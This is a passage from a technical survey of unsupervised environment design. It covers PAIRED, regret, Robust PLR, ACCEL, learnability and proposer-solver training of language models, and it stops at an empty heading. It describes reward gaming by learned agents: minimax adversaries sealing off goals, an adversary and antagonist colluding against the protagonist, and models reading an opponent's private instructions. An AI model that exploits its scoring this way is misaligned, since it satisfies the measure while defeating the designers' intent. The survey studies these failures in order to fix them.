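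A formula like this only approximates the stewards' judgement. If it leaves out a kind of contact that they would penalise, the formula gives the agent no incentive to avoid it. GT Sophy's first set of races was useful partly because real stewards judged its driving, which provided feedback that training against the formula alone could not.

Designers can give language models such rules in words. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, one sentence about which instructions took priority stopped the cheating. But in Roth and colleagues' two-player games, many models read their opponent's private instructions, which no rule explicitly prohibited. A model can follow a written rule without extra training, but the rule has to cover the case that arises.

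Another way to make a match fairer is to give the human a head start, as when Shin Jin-seo received two extra stones in his 2026 match against KataGo. A head start given only on the day of the match does not change what the program has learned. OpenAI's courier rule, by contrast, applied throughout the first weeks of training.

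## Adversaries that build unsolvable levels, and regret as the remedy

The layout of a training environment can shape an agent's habits as much as a special rule like OpenAI's extra couriers, and designers often have to choose that layout without knowing what the agent will face later.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The objects could lie in countless arrangements, some of them stacked, and the developer may not know which are typical. It is much easier to specify that the position of each object can vary and let an algorithm choose the arrangements. Dennis and colleagues call this unsupervised environment design (UED).

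However, the algorithm needs its own goal. If that goal is to find situations the agent handles badly, the algorithm tends to build levels that no agent could solve.

### Free parameters

In UED, the developer supplies an environment with some details left open, called its free parameters. Θ is the set of their possible settings, and choosing one setting, θ, produces a complete level. In a maze, θ might give the positions of the agent, the goal and every block. θ can also change during an episode, for example if it describes forces that push on a robot at each step.

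The transition function now takes θ as an extra input:

next state = T(state, action, θ)

The same step forward can therefore move an agent in one maze and run it into a block in another.

A level-selection rule Λ takes the agent's current policy π and assigns each level a probability. The agent trains on levels drawn from Λ(π), and the process repeats with its updated policy. If the probabilities depend on π, the levels change as the agent learns, which *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes as an autocurriculum. The level builder takes the place of the opponent in self-play.

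### Random choice

The simplest rule, domain randomisation, gives every setting the same probability regardless of the agent. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea in robotics back to at least 1997.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used domain randomization to train a network that locates objects on a table (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*). The network saw only simulated images, with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and most of them looked nothing like a real room. It could still locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. The aim is to vary the simulated images so much that the network can treat real ones as another variation.

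A level builder that chooses levels at random has nothing to exploit. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats random choice as a teacher that gets the same reward for every level. But random choice cannot make levels harder as the agent improves, and it rarely produces structured levels.

Dennis and colleagues used mazes with 13 × 13 = 169 open squares. If 50 blocks are placed at random in a maze of this size, they cover about 43 squares, because some land on top of others. With 43 blocks, the chance that a particular row is a wall with exactly one gap is about 1 in 5 million, so an agent could train for a long time without seeing such a wall. In *PAIRED*, Jaques and Dennis (2021) show that an agent trained on such mazes failed in a simple four-room layout because it had not learned to walk around walls.

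### Why the minimax adversary walls off the goal

A second approach is to train the level builder as well. A minimax adversary receives the negative of the agent's score, so it looks for the level where the agent does worst:

Λ(π) = the θ that minimises U(π, θ)

Here U(π, θ) is the average return of policy π on level θ. The agent and the adversary are therefore playing a zero-sum game.

The approach originated in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) as a way to train simulated robots to cope with differences between simulation and reality, such as unexpected friction. An adversary pushed on the robot's body and earned reward only when the robot failed. The researchers trained 50 policies for each task. On four tasks, including walking and swimming, robots trained this way earned more reward on average than robots trained without an adversary,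 even when nothing pushed them during the test.

Pinto and colleagues limited the adversary's strength, however, and warned that an unreasonably strong one could always prevent success. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a driving experiment in which training against a zero-sum adversary produced drivers that were neither safe nor efficient, probably because the adversary became too strong for them to recover. The most robust driver came from a version that averaged over past play and added a cooperative element to the adversary's reward.

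An adversary that builds mazes has an even easier way to win. Dennis and colleagues gave an agent that reached the goal at step M, out of a maximum of T, a reward of

1 − 0.9 × M/T

and an agent that never reached it 0. The adversary therefore does best when the agent scores 0, and it can guarantee this by cutting off the goal. Two blocks are enough if the goal is in a corner, since the agent cannot move diagonally. The minimax adversary did learn to build mazes with unreachable goals.

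An agent can't learn from a sealed maze, because every sequence of actions earns 0 and the rewards give the learning algorithm no basis for making one action more likely than another. The rewards don't push the adversary to change the maze either, because it already earns the highest possible reward and a better agent could not reduce it. A long, solvable maze may also leave a beginner with 0, but the adversary's reward falls once the agent starts to solve it.

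A level builder that earns its reward by making unsolvable levels is a degenerate adversary. It exploits the scoring rule, since the simulator works correctly and the agent needs no special weakness. The researchers wanted levels that were hard and instructive, but they rewarded the adversary only for the agent's low scores. A language model rewarded for setting problems that another model cannot answer has much the same incentive.

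The principle behind the minimax adversary corresponds to the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst outcomes. Decision theorists had already criticised this rule. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied which axioms such rules satisfy. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe a central objection, that maximin depends only on the state of the world with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. They show that if some states always give lower payoffs than all the others, ignoring those states no longer conflicts with Milnor's axioms. A sealed maze is close to such a state, because every policy scores 0 there.

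### Choosing levels by regret

Regret compares the agent's score with the best score anyone could have achieved on the same level:

regret(π, θ) = max U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

The maximum is over all possible policies π*. On an unsolvable level the best achievable score is 0, so an agent that scores 0 has no regret. An adversary rewarded for regret therefore gains nothing by sealing off the goal.

The best achievable score is usually unknown, since finding it would require solving the level perfectly. Dennis and colleagues estimate it by having a second agent, the antagonist, play the same level as the agent they want to train, the protagonist.

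Suppose the adversary can choose among three mazes, each with a limit of 250 steps. In the easy maze, the protagonist reaches the goal after 50 steps and the antagonist after 25. In the hard one, the antagonist needs 100 steps, while the protagonist succeeds in only one run out of four and takes 200 steps when it does. That run earns 0.28, for an average of 0.07. In the third maze, blocks surround the goal. Leaving discounting aside, the scores are:

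| Maze | Protagonist | Antagonist | Minimax adversary's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.82 | 0.91 | −0.82 | 0.09 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.07 | 0.64 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing among the three mazes at random wastes a third of the training on the impossible one. The minimax adversary picks the impossible maze every time, whereas an adversary rewarded for regret picks the one that is hard but solvable.

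If the protagonist learns to solve the hard maze in 110 steps, its score rises to about 0.60 and its regret falls to 0.04, so the adversary has to look for a different maze. The minimax adversary's choice would stay the same.

Regret can even be highest on the easiest level that the protagonist cannot yet solve. If the protagonist always fails in two mazes, and the antagonist solves one in 50 steps and the other in 150, the regrets are 0.82 and 0.46, so the adversary chooses the maze solved in 50 steps. Jaques and Dennis explain that this should produce a curriculum that starts with easy levels and gets gradually harder. The adversary prefers the easier maze only because faster solutions earn a higher reward. If any success earned exactly 1, both mazes would have a regret of 1 and the adversary would have no reason to start with the easier one.

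### The PAIRED algorithm

Dennis and colleagues named their method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED. It starts with random networks for the protagonist, the antagonist and the adversary, then repeats these steps:

1. The adversary chooses a setting θ, which produces a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play that level several times, separately.
3. The algorithm calculates the regret as the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's.
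4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

In practice the regret in step 3 is

regret ≈ (antagonist's best run) − (protagonist's average run)

The best run matters because the antagonist is also still learning. If its four runs on the hard maze scored 0, 0, 0.46 and 0.64, their average would be about 0.28, far below what is possible, and using it would reduce the estimated regret from 0.57 to about 0.2. Dennis and colleagues found that taking the best run reduced noise and rewarded the adversary more accurately for difficult but solvable levels.

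The researchers also tried training only the adversary on regret and the two players on the ordinary maze reward. The players then learned to solve longer mazes, possibly because regret depends on the other player's performance, which neither player can see or control. For the tests on unseen mazes, however, the researchers used players trained on regret.

To build each maze, the adversary placed the agent, then the goal, and then had 50 turns to place blocks, one per turn. A block placed on an occupied square had no effect, so the adversary could build simpler mazes by wasting turns. It also received random numbers for each maze, which let it vary its designs.

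In another version, the adversary moved across the grid square by square, choosing whether to place the agent, the goal, a block or nothing. The mazes that protagonists solved in this version had an average shortest path of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary building square by square mostly produced impossible mazes. Regret is 0 on every impossible maze, so the adversary would have had no signal for which designs were closer to being useful. Regret removes the incentive to build impossible levels, but the adversary still needs to come across some solvable ones by chance.

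### What the theorems guarantee

If the adversary always finds the level with the highest regret, the protagonist does best with a policy whose worst regret is as small as possible. This is called a minimax regret policy. Theorem 1 of Dennis and colleagues gives conditions under which such a policy succeeds on every level where success is possible:

- Every possible result counts as either a success or a failure, and any success scores higher than any failure.
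- The difference between the best and worst success is smaller than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The same is true of the difference between the best and worst failure.
- At least one policy succeeds on every solvable level.

The proof compares each policy's regret with C, the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a regret below C on every level, because the best possible result there is in the same class as its own. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it cannot have the smallest worst-case regret.

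Maximin and random choice lack this guarantee. Suppose one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, and another scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second, where no policy can succeed. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst score is higher. For random choice, suppose there are five levels and any score from 75 to 100 counts as success. One policy scores 75 on every level, and another scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. The second policy has the higher average, 80 against 75, so training on random levels favours it even though it fails on a level where the first succeeds.

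The second condition is hard to meet, and the reward in Dennis and colleagues' own mazes does not meet it. A successful agent earns between 0.1 and almost 1, a range of about 0.9, but the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure.

This could change which policy minimises regret. A cautious explorer might always find the goal but take 225 steps, for a score of 0.19. In a short maze that a perfect player solves in 10 steps, its regret is about 0.77. A faster policy might solve the short maze in 20 steps but never solve a long one where the best possible score is 0.64, so its worst regret is 0.64. If these were the only two policies and mazes, minimax regret would select the faster policy, even though it never solves the long maze.

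A smaller time penalty would avoid the problem. With a reward of 1 − 0.4 × M/T, successes would earn between 0.6 and 1, which meets the condition if there is no discounting. The adversary would still have reason to prefer easier levels.

Another theorem shows that if PAIRED training reaches a Nash equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist could not do better even by changing their policies together, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist. Without this coordination, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is little use if the antagonist is weak.

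Nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which applies PAIRED to web pages, warns that the adversary cannot keep training the protagonist if the antagonist stops improving. The adversary and antagonist can also collude on levels that merely suit the antagonist. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels.

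### The maze results of 2020

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random mazes, a minimax adversary and a version of minimax with small populations of agents and adversaries. The agents saw only a 5-by-5 patch of the maze at a time and had memory to help them explore. Each method had five training runs.

The researchers tracked the length of the shortest path to the goal in the mazes that agents solved. PAIRED's mazes began with short paths and few blocks and became more complex, and its protagonists came to solve mazes with shortest paths averaging about 15 steps. Agents trained with either form of minimax solved mazes with paths about as long as agents trained on random levels did, and all three groups solved mazes with shorter paths than PAIRED's protagonists did.

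The researchers then tested the agents on mazes they had never seen, with ten attempts for each training run. All methods did well in mazes with unfamiliar numbers of scattered blocks, although the minimax agents were significantly worse when there were 50. The differences were larger in mazes that people had designed to be difficult. Success rates in the two hardest were:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
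|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Random levels | 0% | 0% |

With 50 attempts per maze, 40 percent is 20 successes and 18 percent is nine. The attempts came from only five trained agents per method, so the exact rates are uncertain.

A bigger problem with the comparison to random levels is that the random mazes of 2020 had up to 25 blocks, while PAIRED's adversary could place 50, as Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. They reran the experiment with 25 blocks for every method, using ten training runs per method and eight test mazes. After 250 million steps, agents trained on random levels had an average return of 0.4, PAIRED's protagonists 0.2 and the minimax agents 0.0. PAIRED also did worse than random levels when both had 50 blocks. Complete walls are rare even with 50 random blocks, but agents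 trained on random levels evidently learned enough from fragments of walls.

The original runs lasted 3 billion steps, much longer than the new ones, and PAIRED adapts slowly. But the number of blocks cannot fully explain the 2020 result, because agents trained on 25-block random mazes in the new runs had an average return of 0.2 in Labyrinth, where their 2020 counterparts had never succeeded. The original baseline may have been weak for other reasons too.

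The minimax adversary did very badly in both studies, which supports the argument about impossible levels. The claim that PAIRED trains better agents than random choice is much less certain. Regret worked better for selecting levels than as a reward for building them. Jiang and colleagues also tested a method that generates random mazes and trains only on those with the highest estimated regret. Its agents had an average return of 0.6 after the same number of steps.

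### Hopping and walking robots

Dennis and colleagues' locomotion experiment used a one-legged hopping robot in MuJoCo. The free parameters were extra twisting forces on the robot's joints at every step. The protagonist first trained for 100 rounds without an adversary. Over the next 300 rounds, the researchers raised the adversary's maximum strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own, then kept it there.

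Once the minimax adversary reached full strength, it drove the agent's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary also made hopping harder, but it kept the task feasible because it would have lost its reward if the antagonist could not hop either. When the researchers later changed the robot's mass and the friction of the floor, PAIRED's agent performed better than the minimax agent.

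A tighter limit on the adversary's strength might have made minimax training work, as it did for Pinto and colleagues. But someone would have to find the right limit for each task, which PAIRED is meant to make unnecessary. The experiment did not include random forces, so it does not show whether a learning adversary was needed.

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares 14 ways of choosing the terrain on which five simulated four-legged robots train. Each combination of robot and method used the same learning algorithm and was run five times. An attempt succeeded if the robot travelled a set distance without falling. The table gives success rates on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty.

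| Training terrain | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty | 84.5% | 34.9% | 20.0% | 20.9% | 14.9% |
| Random, a tenth of full difficulty | 90.2% | 61.6% | 33.2% | 59.5% | 14.1% |
| Harder after success, easier after failure | 87.7% | 62.3% | 34.1% | 60.1% | 16.5% |
| PAIRED | 81.7% | 28.9% | 11.3% | 23.0% | 17.6% |

PAIRED was among the best methods only on Spot, where all the methods did about equally badly. It also took nearly twice as long to run, because the antagonist needs training too. For the other four robots, simply making random terrain easier worked much better than PAIRED, although the test terrain was also fairly easy.

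Gilewicz and colleagues also tested the robots on terrain that no method had used in training, such as staircases and trenches. Training on easy random terrain lost most of its lead over PAIRED in these tests, with success rates of 38.6 against 37.3 percent on Go1 and 28.3 against 27.1 percent on Barkour. The rule that raised the difficulty after success and lowered it after failure reached 45.8 percent on Go1 and 42.8 percent on Barkour. Like PAIRED, this rule is meant to keep the terrain close to what the robot can manage, but it uses the robot's own results and needs no adversary or estimate of regret.

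## How regret-based training fails

An adversary rewarded for regret gains nothing by building impossible levels, but it can still earn a high reward without teaching the protagonist much. It might make the same task harder for one player than for the other, or keep choosing levels on which the protagonist cannot improve. The estimate of regret can also be wrong.

### Pushing harder on the protagonist

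Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which PAIRED's developers tried and failed to train a simulated robot while the adversary disturbed its movements. The adversary could change a joint's resistance during an episode. It appeared to distinguish between the two agents, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This increased the gap between their scores, which both the adversary and the antagonist had an incentive to widen.

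Suppose the protagonist and antagonist are equally skilled, and each scores 80 under weak forces and 10 under strong ones. If both face the same forces, the regret is 0. If the antagonist gets the weak forces and the protagonist the strong ones, the regret is 70, although the antagonist is no more skilled.

This kind of collusion is harder in a maze, because the adversary places every block before either agent moves. It can still choose mazes that suit the antagonist, but it cannot alter a maze in response to the agent playing it. When the adversary can change settings during play, it can react to the robot's movements, so two agents that move differently can face different forces.

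Dharna and colleagues did not establish exactly how the adversary told the agents apart. They suggest that the protagonist and antagonist may have begun to visit different states, which would have let the adversary infer from the current state which agent it was facing. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognise.

If this explanation is right, the protagonist could in principle have escaped by moving like the antagonist, but it would have had to discover those movements while strong forces disrupted everything it tried. Changing the settings during play does not always lead to collusion. In the published hopping experiment, the adversary also applied forces at every step, and training worked. A possible fix is to make the adversary choose the whole sequence of forces in advance. Both agents would then face the same sequence, but the adversary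 could no longer test how well a robot recovers from a push at a bad moment.

### When the antagonist is a poor yardstick

PAIRED can also misjudge a level that is the same for both agents, because the antagonist is still learning and may be far from the best possible player. Suppose a perfect driver would score 900 on either of two race tracks:

| Track | Antagonist | Protagonist | True regret | Measured regret |
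|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 850 | 200 | 700 | 650 |
| Winding | 300 | 250 | 650 | 50 |

The protagonist has almost as much to learn on the winding track, but the adversary earns 13 times as much for the round one.

Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a car-racing game where the adversary drew each track by placing up to 12 control points. PAIRED's tracks became simpler during training, and its protagonist drove badly even on simple ones. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues examined this failure more closely in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) and found that track complexity fell sharply after about 2 million of the 5 million training steps. At the end of training, the protagonist still could not drive round tracks that were easy for the antagonist, even though both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

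In this case, the measured regret correctly reflected something the protagonist could not do. But practising on round tracks did not help the protagonist improve, so the adversary had no incentive to generate different ones.

### Replaying and editing levels

Jiang and colleagues' replay-guided design can work without an antagonist or a learned level builder. In the version called Robust PLR (prioritized level replay), a random generator produces levels and the agent plays them without learning from them. The algorithm stores the levels with the highest estimated regret. In other episodes, it picks a stored level for the agent to train on, favouring levels with high estimated regret and levels it has not used recently.

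It seems wasteful to play a level and learn nothing from it. But training on random levels can pull the agent towards doing well on typical levels at the expense of the worst ones. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a share p of training uses regret-selected levels and the rest uses random ones, the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium exceeds the minimum by at most

2 × (highest possible return − lowest possible return) × (1 − p)

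This limit is zero when p is 1, but when p is one half it equals the whole range of returns and so guarantees very little. The theory only covers equilibrium, but the results agreed with it. On 20 copies of Formula One tracks, agents that skipped learning on random levels beat agents that learned from every level, despite making half as many updates.

Without an antagonist, the algorithm needs another way to estimate regret. Jiang and colleagues used two scores, both of which rely on the agent's value function, its running estimate of the points still to come:

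- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the value function's prediction. If the agent once scored 0.64 and the prediction is 0.07, the score is 0.57.
- Positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which play went better than predicted and ignores the moments when it went worse.

Both scores tend to be low on impossible levels, where the agent never does well.

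Random generation works less well as levels get larger, because useful levels become rarer. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore added level editing, in a method called ACCEL. ACCEL starts with very simple levels, such as empty rooms. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few small changes to it, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal, and keeps the edited level if its estimated regret is high enough. This relies on the assumption that a small edit usually changes the regret only slightly.

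Parker-Holder and colleagues tested agents on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than those in training. ACCEL's agents solved 53 percent and Robust PLR's 25 percent, while the other methods failed. With a two-legged walker on rough terrain, ACCEL reached close to 75 percent of the best possible performance, almost three times Robust PLR's result. Starting with simple levels was especially important for the walker, which fits the finding that four-legged robots often did well after training on easy random terrain. The researchers warn that some games, such as hide-and-seek, have no obvious simple level to start from, since a level that is easy for the agents may be complicated to design.

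### Repairs to PAIRED

Mediratta and colleagues kept PAIRED's learned adversary and tried to improve it. They found that building levels is very hard to learn. In the maze game, the adversary has to set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward, while both players keep changing. The adversary often settled on a narrow range of designs long before training ended.

The researchers tried three changes. The first was an entropy bonus, which rewarded the adversary and both players for keeping their choices varied. The second was imitation, which trained the protagonist to copy the antagonist's actions or, in a two-way version, trained each to copy the other. Imitation targeted the failure on the round tracks, where the antagonist had already found a way to drive. The third replaced the learned adversary with ACCEL's random editing.

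They tested the first two changes by training on mazes with 25 blocks and averaging success rates over 12 unfamiliar mazes:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| With one-way imitation | 18% |
| With entropy bonus | 45% |
| With one-way imitation and entropy bonus | 59% |
| With two-way imitation and entropy bonus | 39% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

The best combination of repairs depended on the task. On the Formula One tracks, two-way imitation with an entropy bonus beat Robust PLR by a clear margin. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus alone worked best. Random editing helped PAIRED on the two-legged walker, but it still did worse than ACCEL. Someone using PAIRED on a new task would probably have to test several repairs, which makes an automatic method somewhat less appealing.

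### Regret that cannot fall

Even an exact measure of regret can lead to bad training. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that the agent cannot tell apart. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. The agent receives +1 for finding the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong side. Its safest policy is to guess at random, which earns 0 on average. An agent that knew where the goal was would earn 1, so the guessing agent's regret is 1 in both mazes, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

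The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, which are worth 0.9 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it does not. Consider two agents that both guess in the T-mazes:

| Agent | Regret in each T-maze | Regret in ordinary mazes | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves ordinary mazes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never solves ordinary mazes | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Minimax regret ranks the two agents equally. The adversary gets the most reward by choosing T-mazes every time, so the second agent may never get the practice it needs. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The theorem that a minimax regret policy solves every solvable level does not apply here, because it assumes a single policy can succeed on all of them.

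Beukman and colleagues address this by training in rounds. The first round is ordinary minimax regret training. The algorithm then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose, removes those levels, and trains on the rest. In the example, the agent keeps guessing in T-mazes and spends the second round learning ordinary mazes. They prove that each round preserves the worst-case guarantee and never increases the worst regret on the remaining levels. The fixed behaviour may still be a poor choice on a later level that looks the same at first.

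*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* tests ReMiDi, a practical version of its method, in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The agent earns +1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other, and the adversary decides whether to reveal the answer. When the adversary hides it, the payoffs are ten times as large. A random guess then earns about −9.7 on average, for a regret of about 19.7, while regret can never exceed 2 when the answer is visible. Robust PLR, using exact regret, trained its agent almost entirely on games with the answer hidden. The agent did no better than chance in those games, which is unavoidable, but it also failed when it could see the answer. ReMiDi's agent was always right when it could see the answer.

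Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce stagnation and acknowledge that it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that inaccurate estimates of regret may keep the adversary from settling on the worst levels, so more accurate estimates could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which sequences of events are possible on which levels, and this is often impractical to work out.

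### What the regret scores track

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined how well MaxMC and PVL identify useful levels. Using the best agent that the older variant of Robust PLR had trained with MaxMC in a robot navigation game, they collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent always failed to those it always solved. They then compared each level's MaxMC and PVL scores with the agent's success rate on that level.

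Rutherford and colleagues conclude that the scores track success rate rather than regret, so agents spend much of their training on levels they have already mastered. The evidence is somewhat uneven. MaxMC was only slightly correlated with success rate. PVL was weakly correlated with a measure of how much the agent could learn, but it varied so much that many solved levels scored as highly as useful ones. They suspect the problem lies in the value function, because the robot sees too little of its surroundings to predict its future reward well.

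The measure they prefer is learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is

p × (1 − p)

A level's score is the agent's success rate, which is its chance of a success to learn from, multiplied by its failure rate, which is its room for improvement. A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, the maximum, and one it solves 90 percent of the time scores 0.09. Impossible and fully mastered levels both score 0, so the method doesn't need an antagonist or an estimate of the best possible result.

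The Sampling for Learnability (SFL) algorithm typically tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the agent on an equal mix of these and new random levels, and replaces the stored set every 50 updates.

To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the small percentage on which each agent did worst, and retested the agent on those. SFL did better than the replay methods and ACCEL in the navigation game. In the standard maze game, most methods performed about equally on hand-designed mazes, but SFL was clearly better on the worst levels.

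In the single-robot navigation game, the only other method that matched SFL used almost exact regret and chose only from levels known to be solvable. This suggests that regret works well for choosing levels when the algorithm can measure it. When the same method could also choose unsolvable levels, it did poorly because it scored levels by the agent's failure rate and so, like the minimax adversary, favored unsolvable ones.

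Learnability does not solve the T-maze problem. An agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so both T-mazes get the maximum score of 0.25 even though practice cannot help. SFL would still train on some ordinary mazes, because half of its levels are random. The learnability formula also works only for games with two outcomes, success and failure.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extended learnability to games with graded scores by using the variance of the agent's returns. In a game where success scores 1 and failure scores 0, this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of success.

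Regret-based training is not guaranteed to reach equilibrium. One method addresses this with an adversary that adjusts the probabilities of levels in a stored set and earns a bonus for spreading them out. With regret as the score, training provably converges to a point where small changes benefit neither the agent nor the adversary much. This is weaker than finding the best policy overall, and the tested versions relaxed some of the proof's assumptions because doing so improved performance. The method beat earlier ones in two of three environments.

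*TRACED* (2025) tries to improve regret estimates by adding the agent's errors in predicting what will happen next, along with a score called co-learnability. It reports that each addition helped.

Mead and colleagues studied mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore the key, so the few that require it are easy to miss. PVL is badly suited to finding them because it favours levels where the agent does better than expected. Mead and colleagues' score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), favours levels where the agent's prospects turn out worse than expected, such as when the value function's estimate rises to 0.6 as the agent approaches the goal and falls to 0.1 when it meets a locked door. An overoptimistic value function could give an impossible level a high score, so MNA assigns 0 to any level the agent has not solved. This also excludes solvable levels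 that are still too hard for the agent.

The level builder DEGen creates each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, so it can receive credit for individual parts instead of a single reward for the whole maze. Although the maze is built during play, the collusion in the PAIRED experiment cannot occur because there is no antagonist to favour.

In standard mazes, DEGen performed about as well as the best replay methods. In mazes with a key and door, it performed best and SFL did poorly. Methods in the Robust PLR family did very badly in those mazes with MaxMC or PVL, but much better with MNA. DEGen's lead grew when the training mazes were larger.

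On walking robots, no method leads everywhere. These are the success rates that Gilewicz and colleagues measured for seven methods on terrain that none had used in training:

| Method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder after success, easier after failure | 58.9% | 45.8% | 27.7% | 42.8% | 11.9% |
| ACCEL | 57.5% | 45.1% | 33.4% | 38.3% | 17.1% |
| Robust PLR with learnability | 55.9% | 40.5% | 24.8% | 45.2% | 15.4% |
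| Robust PLR with PVL | 55.1% | 38.3% | 24.1% | 37.0% | 10.2% |
| Random, full difficulty | 52.5% | 30.2% | 20.4% | 22.3% | 9.9% |
| PAIRED | 50.4% | 37.3% | 10.0% | 27.1% | 14.9% |
| PAIRED with two-way imitation | 39.9% | 21.1% | 0.1% | 35.2% | 23.2% |

The simple rule in the first row was the most consistent method. It was the best, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 of 20 combinations of robot and test, compared with 11 for ACCEL and none for random terrain at full difficulty. Learnability did better than PVL on all five robots, though only slightly on some. Two-way imitation made PAIRED the best of the 14 methods on Spot but almost useless on Go2.

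These rankings also depend on how researchers measure the amount of training. Mead and colleagues gave each method the same number of updates, but DEGen took about four times as long to run as the replay methods. Gilewicz and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulated steps but did not count those of PAIRED's antagonist, which favoured PAIRED. Rutherford and colleagues matched computing time in some of their experiments, which is a fairer test of SFL because SFL spends extra time trying out levels. Like SFL, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* selects levels by learnability, but a language model writes its levels as code.

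## Language models that set their own problems

A language model can write problems for itself to solve, as well as levels for a game. It writes the problems in one role, called the proposer, and answers them in another, called the solver. Reinforcement learning then trains it on the results. Researchers hope that models trained this way can keep improving after human-written problems run out.

### Absolute Zero

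Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model to propose and solve problems, without using any problems written by people. Each problem involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from a description and some examples. The proposer writes programs and inputs, and a computer runs the programs to get the correct outputs. The computer rejects any program that crashes, uses certain risky software packages or gives different outputs on two runs.

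The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that are correct:

reward = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise

This favours problems that the solver rarely gets right, but a very hard problem will probably defeat every attempt and earn nothing. If the solver has a chance p of success on each of n attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

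(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares this, for eight attempts, with a reward for failure alone and with the learnability score p(1 − p).

| Solver's chance of success | Reward for failure alone | Proposer's expected reward | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
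| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proposer's reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

Training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size, trained on problems that people had collected, scored 1.8 points lower. It is less clear how much the proposer's reward contributed. On a general-purpose model of the same size, full training raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8, and training only the solver raised it to 45.4. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated this comparison with a coding model. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty helped on coding (56.9, against 55.0 with solver-only training) but not on maths (47.7 against 48.0), although the solver-only figures come from a single run.

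### Copies and impossible requests

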